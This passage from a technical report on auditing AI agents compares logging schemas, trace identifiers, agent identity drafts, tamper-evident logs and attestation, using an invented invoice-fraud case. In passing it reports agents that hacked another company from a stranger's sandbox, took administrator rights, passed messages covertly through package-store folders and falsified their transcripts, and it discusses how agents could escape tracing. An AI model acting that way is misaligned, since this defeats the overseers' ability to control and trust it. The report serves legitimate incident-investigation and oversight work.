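| Place in the task | Trace identifier and parent span | `trace.uid` and `trace.span.uid` |
| Severity | No generative AI attribute | `severity_id`: 1 (informational) |

Both records show a successful payment, so the mismatched account numbers are still the only sign of fraud. With default settings, the OpenTelemetry trace would contain neither account number. The OCSF record could contain both, but only in fields that the firm or its software vendor names itself. The firm could also record amounts in either cents or euros and still follow the schema.

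Every OCSF event includes the agent, session and model, so an analyst can understand a single event on its own. OpenTelemetry records the agent, model and tool on separate spans. If the `invoke_agent` span is missing, the span that records a payment doesn't identify the agent that made it.

A firm using OCSF could name either the agent or the clerk as the user who acted. A firm that follows OWASP would name the agent and mark it as an "AI Agent". Another firm might reasonably name the clerk, because the agent was logged in under the clerk's account. An investigator who searched both firms' records for payments by agents would then miss the second firm's payments.

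Translating a trace from OpenTelemetry to OCSF loses some of its structure. A call to the model and a call to the bank can both become API events, so the translator has to record the difference in a text label. To keep the order and nesting of steps, the translator must also copy the trace and span identifiers, as OWASP does in its third example. Model settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, have no obvious place in an API event.

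In the other direction, an `execute_tool` span has no counterpart for the severity rating, the clerk's identity or the addresses of the machines at each end. A firm could add them using attributes from outside the generative AI conventions or names of its own, but the translator would have to be set up to do so. Losing the addresses could make related incidents harder to link, since a hostname helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their cases.

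A firm that needs both formats should therefore keep the original record and use the translation to search it. A second translator can recover the data that the first put under `unmapped` only if it is given the field names the first one used.

### Fields that an incident analyst would miss

To explain why an agent was able to do something, an analyst needs facts about its authority as well as its actions. The table below shows which of these facts OpenTelemetry's generative AI attributes and OCSF's API Activity class cover. The OCSF entries are based on the stated purpose of the two objects in the `ai_operation` profile.

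| What the analyst needs | OpenTelemetry | OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the action | No field | Partly: the general `actor` object can name a user and hold authorisation results |
| Where the instruction came from | Partly: opt-in messages have a role, such as user or tool | Partly: `message_context` covers roles and sessions |
| Which agent delegated to which | Partly: one agent's span can sit beneath another's | Partly: OWASP lists one agent as the source and the other as the destination |
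| Human approvals | No field | No dedicated field |
| Permissions the agent held | No field | Only as far as an authorisation result shows them |
| Version of the model | Yes | Yes, in `ai_model` |
| Version of the safeguards | No field | No dedicated field |
| Permitted scope of the task | Partly: an opt-in list of the available tools | No dedicated field |

OpenTelemetry's gaps reflect what engineers wanted it for. Its old attribute list, *Gen AI*, has 50 current entries, all marked as moved to the new repository. Twelve describe a request to a model, mostly its settings, and five count tokens. None covers authorisation, approval or permissions, though the new repository may now include such fields. OCSF covers authorisation better because security teams have always needed to know which account did something and whether a policy allowed it.

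The role labels would help in the invoice case if the firm had turned on message capture. The clerk's request would have the role "user" and the forged email would have the role "tool", so an analyst could see that the wrong account number came from outside the conversation. But a genuine email would have the same label as the forged one. No attribute links the account number in the payment to the message it came from, so the analyst would have to search the text for the match.

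The schemas also record only part of a delegation. When one agent's span is nested under another's, it shows that the parent agent started the child agent, but not whether the parent also passed on permission to spend money. OWASP's third example records a `task_delegation` operation from a planning agent to an executing agent, with a one-line reason, but has no field for the authority that went with the task.

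Neither schema has a safeguards field, so a record could identify the exact model without showing whether its safety filters were on. This matters for the 2026 incidents because those agents were running without the usual public protections. Someone comparing a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in a product would first need to know whether the filters were on in each case.

Scope is perhaps the hardest to reduce to a field. OpenTelemetry can list the tools an agent had, but a single tool, such as a command line, can do almost anything. Like a network-access field, a scope field would also record the limits a company intended, which may differ from the actual limits.

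A usable approval field would need to show who or what gave the approval, for which action and amount, and when. If the field were yes-or-no and both firms entered "yes", the record would lose Zhao's distinction between a click in a chat window and a permission issued by a separate server. Companies can already add more detailed fields to either schema, and some presumably do, but with field names of their own.

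### A draft with more of the missing fields

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that covers more of these questions. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it to the IETF as an individual Internet-Draft, and the second version is dated 19 August 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it is not an IETF standard. The label "Standards Track" on the first page means that Sharif wants it to become one. A working group would normally have to adopt the draft first, and it would then need wide review and approval from the IETF's steering group. The IETF tells readers to cite drafts only as work in progress, and this one will expire on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews or replaces it.

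The draft has 12 mandatory fields. One gives the type of action, and its seven values include decisions, delegations and escalations as well as tool calls. Another gives the outcome, which can be "denied" or "escalated" as well as a success, a failure or a timeout. A firm whose own rules blocked the payment to the thief could therefore record the near miss in a standard way. OpenTelemetry's list of operations has no entry for a decision not to act. If the harness blocked the payment before running the tool, there might be no `execute_tool` span.

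A third mandatory field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif added it because, under the first version, a log written entirely afterwards could meet every requirement without showing that any check preceded the action. The draft now requires a record in advance when a decision ends in a denial or a referral to a human. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires one before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as writing to a database or sending a message.

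The optional fields include standard reasons for a denial, for example that the agent lacked a permission or that someone had revoked its identity. Another optional field, `human_override`, records a pseudonym or role for the person who stepped in, the reason, and what the agent would otherwise have done. Because it covers interventions, it doesn't quite fit a clerk who only clicks "approve". The mandatory `trust_level` field could mislead a hurried reader, since it measures how well other parties have verified the agent's identity, not whether anyone authorised the payment. The draft has no general field for the version of the safeguards or the permitted scope.

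Sharif's draft is meant to keep raw personal data out of the records by storing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the input and output. An investigator could use the hash to verify the forged email if the firm still had it, but couldn't recover the thief's account number from the hash if the firm had deleted the email. OpenTelemetry by default leaves out the text and doesn't require a hash, so Sharif's draft keeps slightly more evidence but requires computing and storing a hash for each step.

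OpenTelemetry and OCSF don't have to adopt Sharif's fields, but either could include the outcome values and reasons for denial as ordinary attributes. These would be among the easier gaps to fill, because the harness or permission server already has information about its own refusals.

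## Can records from different companies be joined into one timeline?

Shared field names make two logs readable side by side, but they don't show which entries belong together. Even if the invoice firm and its bank filled in every field the same way, an investigator would still have to find the agent's payment among all the transfers the bank made that afternoon.

To be joined, the entries also need a common identifier, or enough matching details to replace one. The clocks that timestamp them have to agree, or the investigator has to know how far apart they are. Each agent needs a stable identity, because an agent's name in the firm's log, a login in the mail host's log and a network address in the bank's log may all refer to the same program.

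The logs also have to show who acted for whom. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

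### How a trace identifier travels

Ordinary web software already has a standard way to pass on a common identifier. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header, `traceparent`, which is a line of information sent with a web request. In one of its examples, `00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`, the four parts are the version of the format, the trace identifier, the identifier of the caller's current step (the "parent") and a flag.

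1. A request without the header reaches a system. The system creates a trace identifier, preferably at random so that no other trace in the world has the same one, and a shorter identifier for its own step.
2. It puts both into the header of each request that it sends to other systems for this task.
3. The next system checks that the header is valid and logs its own step under the same trace identifier, with the caller's step as the parent.
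4. If that system calls another, it keeps the trace identifier but replaces the caller's step identifier with its own.
5. Later, someone with access to all the logs searches for the trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to put the steps in order.

The standard specifies the header, but each company decides what to log. The flag in the header indicates that the calling system may have kept a record. This helps both systems keep the same sample of traces, but the receiving system can ignore the flag.

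The format allows a trace to span several companies, but companies have reasons to stop it at their boundary. W3C warns that an attacker could use the trace header to overload a public service with tracing work, run up its monitoring bill or forge colliding identifiers that make its monitoring data useless. A service may therefore discard an outsider's header and start a new trace. W3C asks for as few restarts as possible because each one breaks the link to the earlier records.

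The header is also defined only for web requests. An email, or a file that one agent leaves for another, needs its own agreed place for the identifier. Even an unbroken trace is stored across several companies' databases, which no single investigator can normally search.

### One download in three logs

In this invented example, an AI developer is testing two copies of an agent, which it logs as runs 311 and 312. Both find an access key in old code and start jobs on a cloud host's machines. From there, they use the key to enter another company's file storage. Run 311 downloads a customer list, while run 312 only looks at the folder names.

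The affected company's clock is 90 seconds slow. The cloud host sends many customers' traffic from one shared network address. Identifiers in the log lines below are shortened, including "e5a0", a hash of the stolen key.

| Log | Time in log | Event | Trace | Step | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 14:03:07 | Run 311 starts job 88 | 7c1e | a1 | none |
| Developer | 14:03:08 | Run 312 starts job 89 | 52d0 | a2 | none |
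| Cloud host | 14:01:40 | Job 61, for another customer, contacts the affected company | 9f4b | b1 | none |
| Cloud host | 14:03:11 | Job 88 contacts the affected company | 7c1e | b2 | a1 |
| Cloud host | 14:03:11 | Job 89 contacts the affected company | 52d0 | b3 | a2 |
| Affected company | 14:00:10 | Shared address: opens the public catalogue | 9f4b | c1 | b1 |
| Affected company | 14:01:41 | Shared address: downloads the customer list with key e5a0 | 7c1e | c2 | b2 |
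| Affected company | 14:01:41 | Shared address: lists the folders with key e5a0 | 52d0 | c3 | b3 |
| Affected company | 15:20:05 | Unknown address: downloads the price list with key e5a0 | e810 | c4 | none |

If all three companies pass on the header, one search for 7c1e links the stolen list to job 88 and run 311. The parent identifiers give the right order even though the affected company's log shows the download before the run started. They also expose the clock error, since a download can't happen before the request that caused it.

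Without the three right-hand columns, an investigator comparing times and addresses might wrongly match the download at 14:01:41 to job 61, which contacted the company from the same address one second earlier. Job 61 belongs to a customer who only opened the public catalogue. Jobs 88 and 89 appear to have started too late to be responsible.

If nobody has reset the affected company's clock since the theft, the company could find the error by checking that clock against a reliable one. Jobs 88 and 89 would both match the corrected time, but so would any other customer's job that contacted the company in the same second.

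The stolen key can narrow this down. The affected company can send the others a hash of the key, instead of the key itself, to compare with hashes of the keys in their own records. The cloud host finds no match because the traffic through its network was encrypted. The developer finds the key in the transcripts of both runs. The companies must all hash exactly the same characters by the same method, because even one stray space changes the hash. A hash of a long random key is fairly safe to share, but someone could work out a weak password by hashing likely guesses.

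The investigator now knows that the developer's agents had the key, but can't tell which run took the list because the two jobs used the same address and key in the same second. The transcripts may identify the run if they record which file each job fetched.

The request for the price list leaves a gap in the timeline even if the companies use trace identifiers, because it arrived without a header and the affected company's software started a new trace. The matching hash shows only that someone used the same key. Run 311 may have moved to a machine elsewhere, or a stranger may have found the key in the same old code. OpenAI and Hugging Face were luckier, since the hostname and storage account that connected their cases were much more distinctive than a shared address.

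### Identifiers for agents

A trace identifier is a random number, so it groups entries without naming anyone. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for the agents themselves. The deployer would attach one to certain outputs, such as purchases. The identifier could link the action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and could come with an "agent card" containing further information.

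*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes identifiers for instances, such as one chat session, because knowing only the model is like knowing that an aircraft is a Boeing 747 without knowing which one. Both runs in the example use the same model, but an instance identifier in each request would have let the affected company tell them apart in its own log.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes these identifiers in a wider set of shared systems for attributing agents' actions, shaping their interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. During an incident, responders could use an identifier to stop one harmful agent and leave the others running. But according to the paper, attackers could also steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. The infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is less mature than the rest, according to *The 2026 Singapore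 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

The affected company could not tell what "Run 311" referred to unless it knew whose run it was. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) therefore distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation, from global ones, which work across the internet, and suggests a way to map global identifiers to local ones.

Measures that make an agent's identity more secure can also make the agent harder to track. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends short-lived identities tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. A thief has less time to misuse such an identity, but an investigator following an agent over several weeks would need a reliable list of all the identities it had used.

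### Records of delegation

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose building on Trace Context by adding identity, delegation and authorisation. In one of their sample records, "agent-42" creates a calendar event on behalf of "user-123". In another, the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30. A third shows that the user's approval expanded the agent's calendar access from reading to writing. An investigator could put such records in order to work out what each agent was allowed to do at any moment, which OpenTelemetry's nested spans don't show.

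Delegation is harder to verify between companies. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another IETF draft, describes how a company that receives a request from another organisation's agent has to assess permissions which that organisation issued, usually without any agreement between the two. A sub-agent should never have more authority than the agent that delegated to it, but often only the issuer's own policy enforces this limit, and outsiders can't check it.

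Standards bodies have been working on agent identity since at least October 2025, when a group at the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, published a white paper on it. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed with a concept paper in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how organisations should identify agents and what information an identity must include. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

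NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments on the paper, criticises the common practice of lending a person's login to an agent. It argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system operating them. Companies can start with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people give software limited access to their accounts. Consumers' agents are harder to identify, because a shop may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's login. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still seeking comments on the project's scope and on whether to build a demonstration or produce something else, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI").

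The IETF has several overlapping efforts. In July, one working group was taking final comments on a format for credentials that identify running programs, according to IETF meeting notes. The same group is working on an identity system for AI agents. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares that system with two separate proposals for agent authorisation, both called AAuth.

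The effort closest to incident timelines is *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session towards forming a working group, arguing that existing logs and traces lack a common way to connect a user's intent, the delegations and the resulting actions across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held a session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allotted half an hour to the group's scope and proposed charter and ruled out presentations of draft solutions, so an agreed format does not seem close.

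### Agents that don't carry the identifier

These schemes work best with cooperative agents. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how an organisation that uses Amazon's cloud can distinguish an engineer's actions from those of an agent on the engineer's laptop. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already give a session identifier to the tools they launch, and Steele's method carries that identifier into the cloud's log. Steele assumes that agents generally don't try to hide.

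The main objection is that an agent acting outside its instructions won't reliably pass on its identifier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face directed the attack from a stranger's sandbox, where OpenAI had no software to add a header. An agent can also lose the identifier accidentally if it writes a script that leaves out the header. If it copied another agent's identifier, it could lead investigators to the wrong run, which is worse than having no identifier.

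Supporters of common records can reply that networks and services can record events independently of the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz explicitly do not trust the agent, so in their design each service records the request it received and the accompanying credential, whatever the agent reports. They acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened. A developer could also route its agents' traffic through a gateway, outside the agents' control, that adds the identifier, but any traffic that bypasses the gateway would not get one.

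This addresses the worry about missing events better than the one about joining records. In the example, the affected company recorded the theft of the price list, but the entry contained nothing that could trace the theft to an agent. A credential issued to each agent wouldn't have helped, because the thief used a stolen key.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to link an agent to a customer account at its model provider without the agent's cooperation. An authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, plants distinctive text where the agent will read it, for example the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. When the agent passes the text to its model, the provider logs it under the customer's account. The body then asks the provider to search a narrow time window for that text.

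Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to evade it. Because a malicious operator could filter out or rewrite suspicious codes, the researchers also tested signals in the content, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing those signals removes information that the agent needs for its task.

In the three-company example, a different code in each copy of the customer list could have identified run 311, if the agent gave the list to its model rather than just saving the file. The method can't find agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. Someone also has to plant the code before the agent reads it and know which providers to ask. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can already trace individual cases by combining logs, payment records and legal requests, but they expect agents to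 cause incidents faster than people can trace them this way.

### Identifiers that follow people

An identifier that works across services may also let those services track the person behind the agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of these details, but a shared identifier could help someone combine them. Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

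W3C calls the privacy risks of its trace header "theoretical rather than practical" because the header consists of random numbers. Doty, who reviewed the specification for W3C's privacy group, objected that it played down some tracking risks and left some remedies vague or discouraged them. Kühlewind and Birkholz also consider the risks real, since companies already use trace data to profile accounts and attackers can use it to study a target. A permanent agent identifier would reveal more than a trace identifier, because it would link separate tasks as well as the steps within one.

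Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier for the same agent where services don't need to match their records, or encrypting a shared identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it. With separate identifiers, the cloud host in the example might know run 311 as "q07" and the affected company as "x91". Neither could match its records with the other's without help, but the developer could keep a private list connecting both names to the run. The affected company would still need to know whom to ask, so its identifier would have to name the developer or a trusted intermediary. That reveals less about the user than a global identifier does, but the timeline then depends on whoever keeps the list.

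## Can the records be trusted?

An investigator who has joined several companies' logs into one timeline still has to decide how much to trust each entry. Someone may have changed it later, or the software that wrote it may have detected only part of the action. The most important entry may never have been logged.

### Five places to record an action

Suppose the invoice firm gives its agent a command line, and the agent pays the supplier by writing a script that contacts the bank directly. The payment could leave a record in five places.

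| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | What the agent writes that it did | Whatever the agent omits or gets wrong | The agent, the firm |
| The harness | The command, the script's text and its output | What a program does after the tool call ends | The firm, or an agent that can reach the harness's files |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The purpose of the action, and events on other machines | The machine's administrator, or an agent that gains the same rights |
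| The network | Addresses, times and amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic, and anything that stays on one machine | Whoever runs the network equipment |
| The bank | The amount, the receiving account and the login | Which program used the login, and why | The bank |

Most monitoring products for agents work at the harness level. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on monitoring agents through the operating system, calls them "fundamentally blind" to what happens outside the process they trace. If the script starts a second program that makes another payment an hour later, the harness log won't include it. An operating-system monitor would record the second program, but only as low-level requests, which look much the same whether the money goes to a supplier or a thief.

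The bank has the best evidence that money moved, but its log can't show whether the clerk or the agent sent it if they share a login.

The firm could alter most of these records because it controls the agent, the harness, the machine and usually the local network. Under *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the firm would also protect the logs, although it would have the most to hide after an embarrassing incident.

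### Hash chains

The usual way to expose later changes is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash, or digital fingerprint, also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i-1), e(i))

Here e(i) is event number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the value stored beside the event. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). The hashes in the example below are invented and shortened. A real hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 characters.

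| i | Event e(i) | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier's email gives an account ending in 4471 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Database gives an account ending in 9023 | c21d |
| 3 | Agent pays €1,840 to the account ending in 4471 | 77b0 |

Suppose an employee changes 9023 to 4471 in the second entry to hide the mismatch. Anyone who recalculates h(2) gets 08e4 instead of c21d, which exposes the edit. The employee could replace c21d with 08e4, but h(3) depends on h(2), so the third hash would then be wrong.

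An employee who can write to the whole log could recalculate the third hash too, and the altered chain would pass every internal check. The change can be detected only if someone outside the employee's control has kept the original hash, 77b0. That copy is called an anchor.

Secret keys can also protect older entries. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a logging machine that authenticates each entry with a key, derives the next key from it with a one-way function, and then destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine at entry 500 can't work out the earlier keys, and so can't forge entries 1 to 499. But a trusted second machine holds the first key and can derive all the others, so a firm that controls both machines can still forge older entries.

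Even an unbroken chain leaves three problems.

- **An entry was false from the start.** If the harness wrote 4471 for the database's reply in the first place, the chain faithfully preserves the error. Schneier and Kelsey note that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control of the logging machine.
- **Nobody wrote the entry.** If the payment never passed through the harness, the log contains two events and two correct hashes.
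- **Someone cut off the end.** Without the third row, the first two still form a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic, because the last entries before a break-in are the ones an intruder most wants to remove.

Anchors expose truncation only if it removes events logged before the latest anchor. If the firm sends its latest hash to an outside party after every 100 events, an intruder could still remove up to 99 recent events. Sharif's draft format for agent audit trails recommends a closing record with a count of entries, so a missing closing record is a warning sign. A crashed agent may also leave no closing record, so the draft calls for monitoring systems to add one afterwards.

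Sending entries to another machine as they occur is better than sending only their hashes, because a hash can reveal that an entry was deleted but can't restore it. If entries are copied later, agents may have altered them first. By the time OpenAI copied its agents' message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but could not rule it out.

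Privacy law creates another difficulty because it may require a firm to erase a customer's data from the middle of a chain. Sharif's draft lets the firm replace the record with a marker that keeps the original hash, and checking software then accepts the break. A firm could misuse this to remove an awkward entry, but the marker would still show the deletion, its date and the type of action.

### Proving one entry among a million

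To check an early entry in a plain hash chain against the latest anchor, an investigator has to recalculate every hash in between. A Merkle tree makes this check much faster. The software hashes each event, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log.

A hash tree with 20 levels of pairing can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, events. To prove that one event is among a million, the firm supplies the event and the neighbouring hash at each level. That is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes in total. The investigator combines the event with these hashes in order and checks that the result matches a root the firm published earlier.

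*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype log of this kind with 80 million events. Proving that a given event was in the log took 3 KB of data, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. The prototype can also prove that today's log still contains everything in last month's. This catches a firm that shows different histories to different people, but only if someone compares the root hashes they received. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody audits the log.

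This could help with incident reporting because the invoice firm could give a regulator a verifiable record of the stolen payment without revealing its other payments. But the firm would still choose which entries to hand over. If it handed over twelve entries and withheld a relevant thirteenth, the regulator could confirm that the twelve were genuine without learning that the thirteenth existed.

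Making records tamper-evident takes little time, storage or money. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchors on a public blockchain. It adds a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline, that would come to less than a second and about 9 MB. Anchoring costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to present two histories, with no false alarms.

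However, Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their system protects events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. They also think a blockchain is justified mainly when the parties don't already have a neutral intermediary they trust. If a reporting law named a regulator or an auditor to receive the anchors, a simpler service would probably be enough.

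### Signatures and sealed hardware

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. The IETF Internet-Draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) aims to assure readers that the recording of an agent's conversation matches the conversation that took place. A signature alone can't do this, because an agent that holds the signing key can sign a false record. Sharif's draft therefore recommends that an independent recorder sign with its own key.

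Hardware attestation can help outsiders check whether a firm has tampered with its recording software. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the machine's administrator can't read or change. The chip then signs a statement identifying the code in that area, and an outsider can check the signature against the chip maker's published keys.

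TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for records based on such statements. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August.

The description of *TRACE v0.1*, a developer preview, includes a sample record for a payments agent. The record gives the model's name and version, hashes of the model's weights and the policy in force, a measurement of the software environment, and the sensitivity of the data. It records the agent's three tool calls only as a single hash and a count. To learn what the calls were, an investigator would need the full list from the firm, and could then use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

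*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes OPAQUE's open-source implementation. The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway in the sealed area. The gateway checks each call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. An outsider can confirm that the gateway applied the approved policy and that nobody replaced that policy afterwards.

Siddique, who works for OPAQUE, acknowledges that attestation has limits. It doesn't prove that the policy is good. If the invoice firm's policy allowed any payment under €2,000, TRACE would produce a valid record of the agent paying the thief. The gateway also can't verify what the bank did with the request, and OPAQUE has not yet extended attestation to the tool's side.

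The hardware itself has weaknesses. Siddique cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and a firm that runs its own servers has that access.

Attestation when a program starts is well established, but continuous attestation while it runs "remains largely undefined", according to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*. A program could pass the check at startup and later come under an attacker's control.

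OPAQUE has used the attack on Hugging Face to argue for TRACE. Its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that with general adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). This claim is too strong, because a gateway around OpenAI's agents could have recorded the commands they sent, but not everything that followed on the stranger's sandbox they had taken over. Attestation does make it much harder for a firm to rewrite its account of the calls that passed through the gateway.

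### The traces that nobody kept

A firm that samples its traces to save money can lose evidence. If it keeps a random 1% of them and an incident appears in only one trace, it has a 99% chance of losing that trace. A hash chain built over the remaining traces would still pass every check, so it would not reveal the loss.

Sampling works well for performance monitoring because engineers want to know about typical behaviour. If 2% of a firm's million traces are slow, a random sample of 10,000 would usually put the figure between 1.7% and 2.3%, which is close enough for engineers to decide whether to act. They can also learn why runs are slow from the slow traces in the sample. But an investigator needs the one trace in which the agent paid the thief, and a sample of that size would probably not include it.

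If an incident spans k traces and the firm keeps each with probability p, the chance that it keeps at least one is 1 - (1 - p)^k. When p is 1%, this is about 10% for ten traces and 63% for a hundred. If 700 agents carried out an attack and each produced one trace, the firm would almost certainly keep at least one, but the investigator would have only about seven traces to explain the attack.

The three incidents Anthropic found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. If Anthropic had kept a random 1% of its transcripts, it would have had a 94% chance of losing all six. Its chance of keeping at least one run from each incident would have been about four in a million.

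Some telemetry systems wait until a trace is finished, then keep it if it was slow or ended in an error. This wouldn't help the invoice firm, because the payment to the thief was quick and successful. The firm would do better to keep every trace in which the agent moved money, sent a message outside the firm or changed a permission. But to write such a rule, the firm would have to know in advance which actions matter. OpenAI's agents sent their messages by creating folders in a package store, and few people would have thought to include that action.

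The alternative is to keep everything for a limited time, but the limit has to be generous. Sharif's draft recommends at least 12 months for systems the EU classes as high-risk and six for others. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have missed it.

Records can also disappear when the logging system fails. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* requires software to capture every event relevant to governance, but forbids the capture from blocking the critical path. If the log's storage fails for long enough, the software can't do both. Under Sharif's rule, high-risk systems must write an entry before any outside action, so a firm that followed it strictly would have to stop its agent's payments whenever the log was down. Stopping the agent seems reasonable for payments, though perhaps not for looking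 up an order.

### Independent capture

Agents can falsify parts of their transcripts, as Wijk and colleagues found in the OpenAI incident. An investigator therefore needs a second record, written by something the agent can't control, before relying on a transcript for an important fact.

Zhao recommends checking each record against the other. For the invoice firm, a payment that appears in the agent's log but not the bank's suggests that the payment failed or the entry is false. A payment that appears only in the bank's log suggests that the agent, or someone else with its login, bypassed the harness.

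Zhao applies this to a firm's claim that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. If the permission log is complete, a single authenticated email without approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the firm needs evidence that it recorded every such email and that each one had approval. In one variation, a storage migration has destroyed an hour of the permission server's log, so nobody can tell whether an email from that hour had approval. The same rule would apply to a company that tells a regulator its agent contacted no other organisations.

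Two logs written by different programs are not necessarily independent. Sharif's draft recommends a separate recorder for agents at higher trust levels because, it argues, the recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. This is persuasive if the concern is tampering by the agent, but less so if the concern is tampering by the firm, which may run both the agent and the recorder. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade the independence of audits, calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". That is a little too strong, since a firm's own log can be strong evidence against it when it records something the firm would rather have hidden.

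Independently recording everything an agent does would be intrusive, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* suggests limiting tamper evidence to the records that matter most. For many of these, an independent record already exists, because the bank logs payments and the mail host logs emails whether or not the firm adopts an agent schema. An agent that works only on the firm's own machines leaves no such outside record, so the firm would have to arrange one, for example by sending operating-system and network logs to a separate company.

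A common schema could help by identifying the component that wrote each entry, as Sharif's draft does when the recorder is separate from the agent. The invoice firm could then report that both its harness and the bank recorded the payment but only the agent recorded the clerk's approval, so a regulator would know to ask the clerk about the approval first.

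## Does a structured record show why the agent acted as it did?

Even if the invoice firm's records are complete and nobody has tampered with them, they may not show why the agent paid the account in the forged email. The log would contain the same three tool calls whether the agent overlooked the number in the database or noticed the difference and assumed that the supplier had changed banks.

### Three kinds of cause

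To organise the possible explanations, Ezell and colleagues adapt methods for studying human error, which trace an accident back from one person's mistake to the practices of the whole organisation. Their framework has three groups of causes:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the code of its harness.
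- Contextual factors belong to the particular run. They include the task, the tools and the information that the agent received.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a sensible action or to carry that action out properly.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to refer to flaws in what an agent does or writes, without assuming that it thinks as a person does.

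An incident can have causes from all three groups. The table applies the framework to the invoice payment.

| Possible cause | Group | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief forged the email | Contextual | The logged email and a call to the supplier |
| The payment tool accepts any account number | Contextual | The tool's documentation |
| The standing instructions don't mention checking account numbers | System | The logged instructions |
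| A recent update made the model more trusting of emails | System | The developer's change log and tests of both versions |
| The agent overlooked the number in the database | Cognitive (observation) | Perhaps the chain of thought; reruns |
| The agent took the mismatch for a change of bank | Cognitive (understanding) | Perhaps the chain of thought; reruns |
| The agent registered the risk but put finishing the task first | Cognitive (decision) | Perhaps the chain of thought; reruns |
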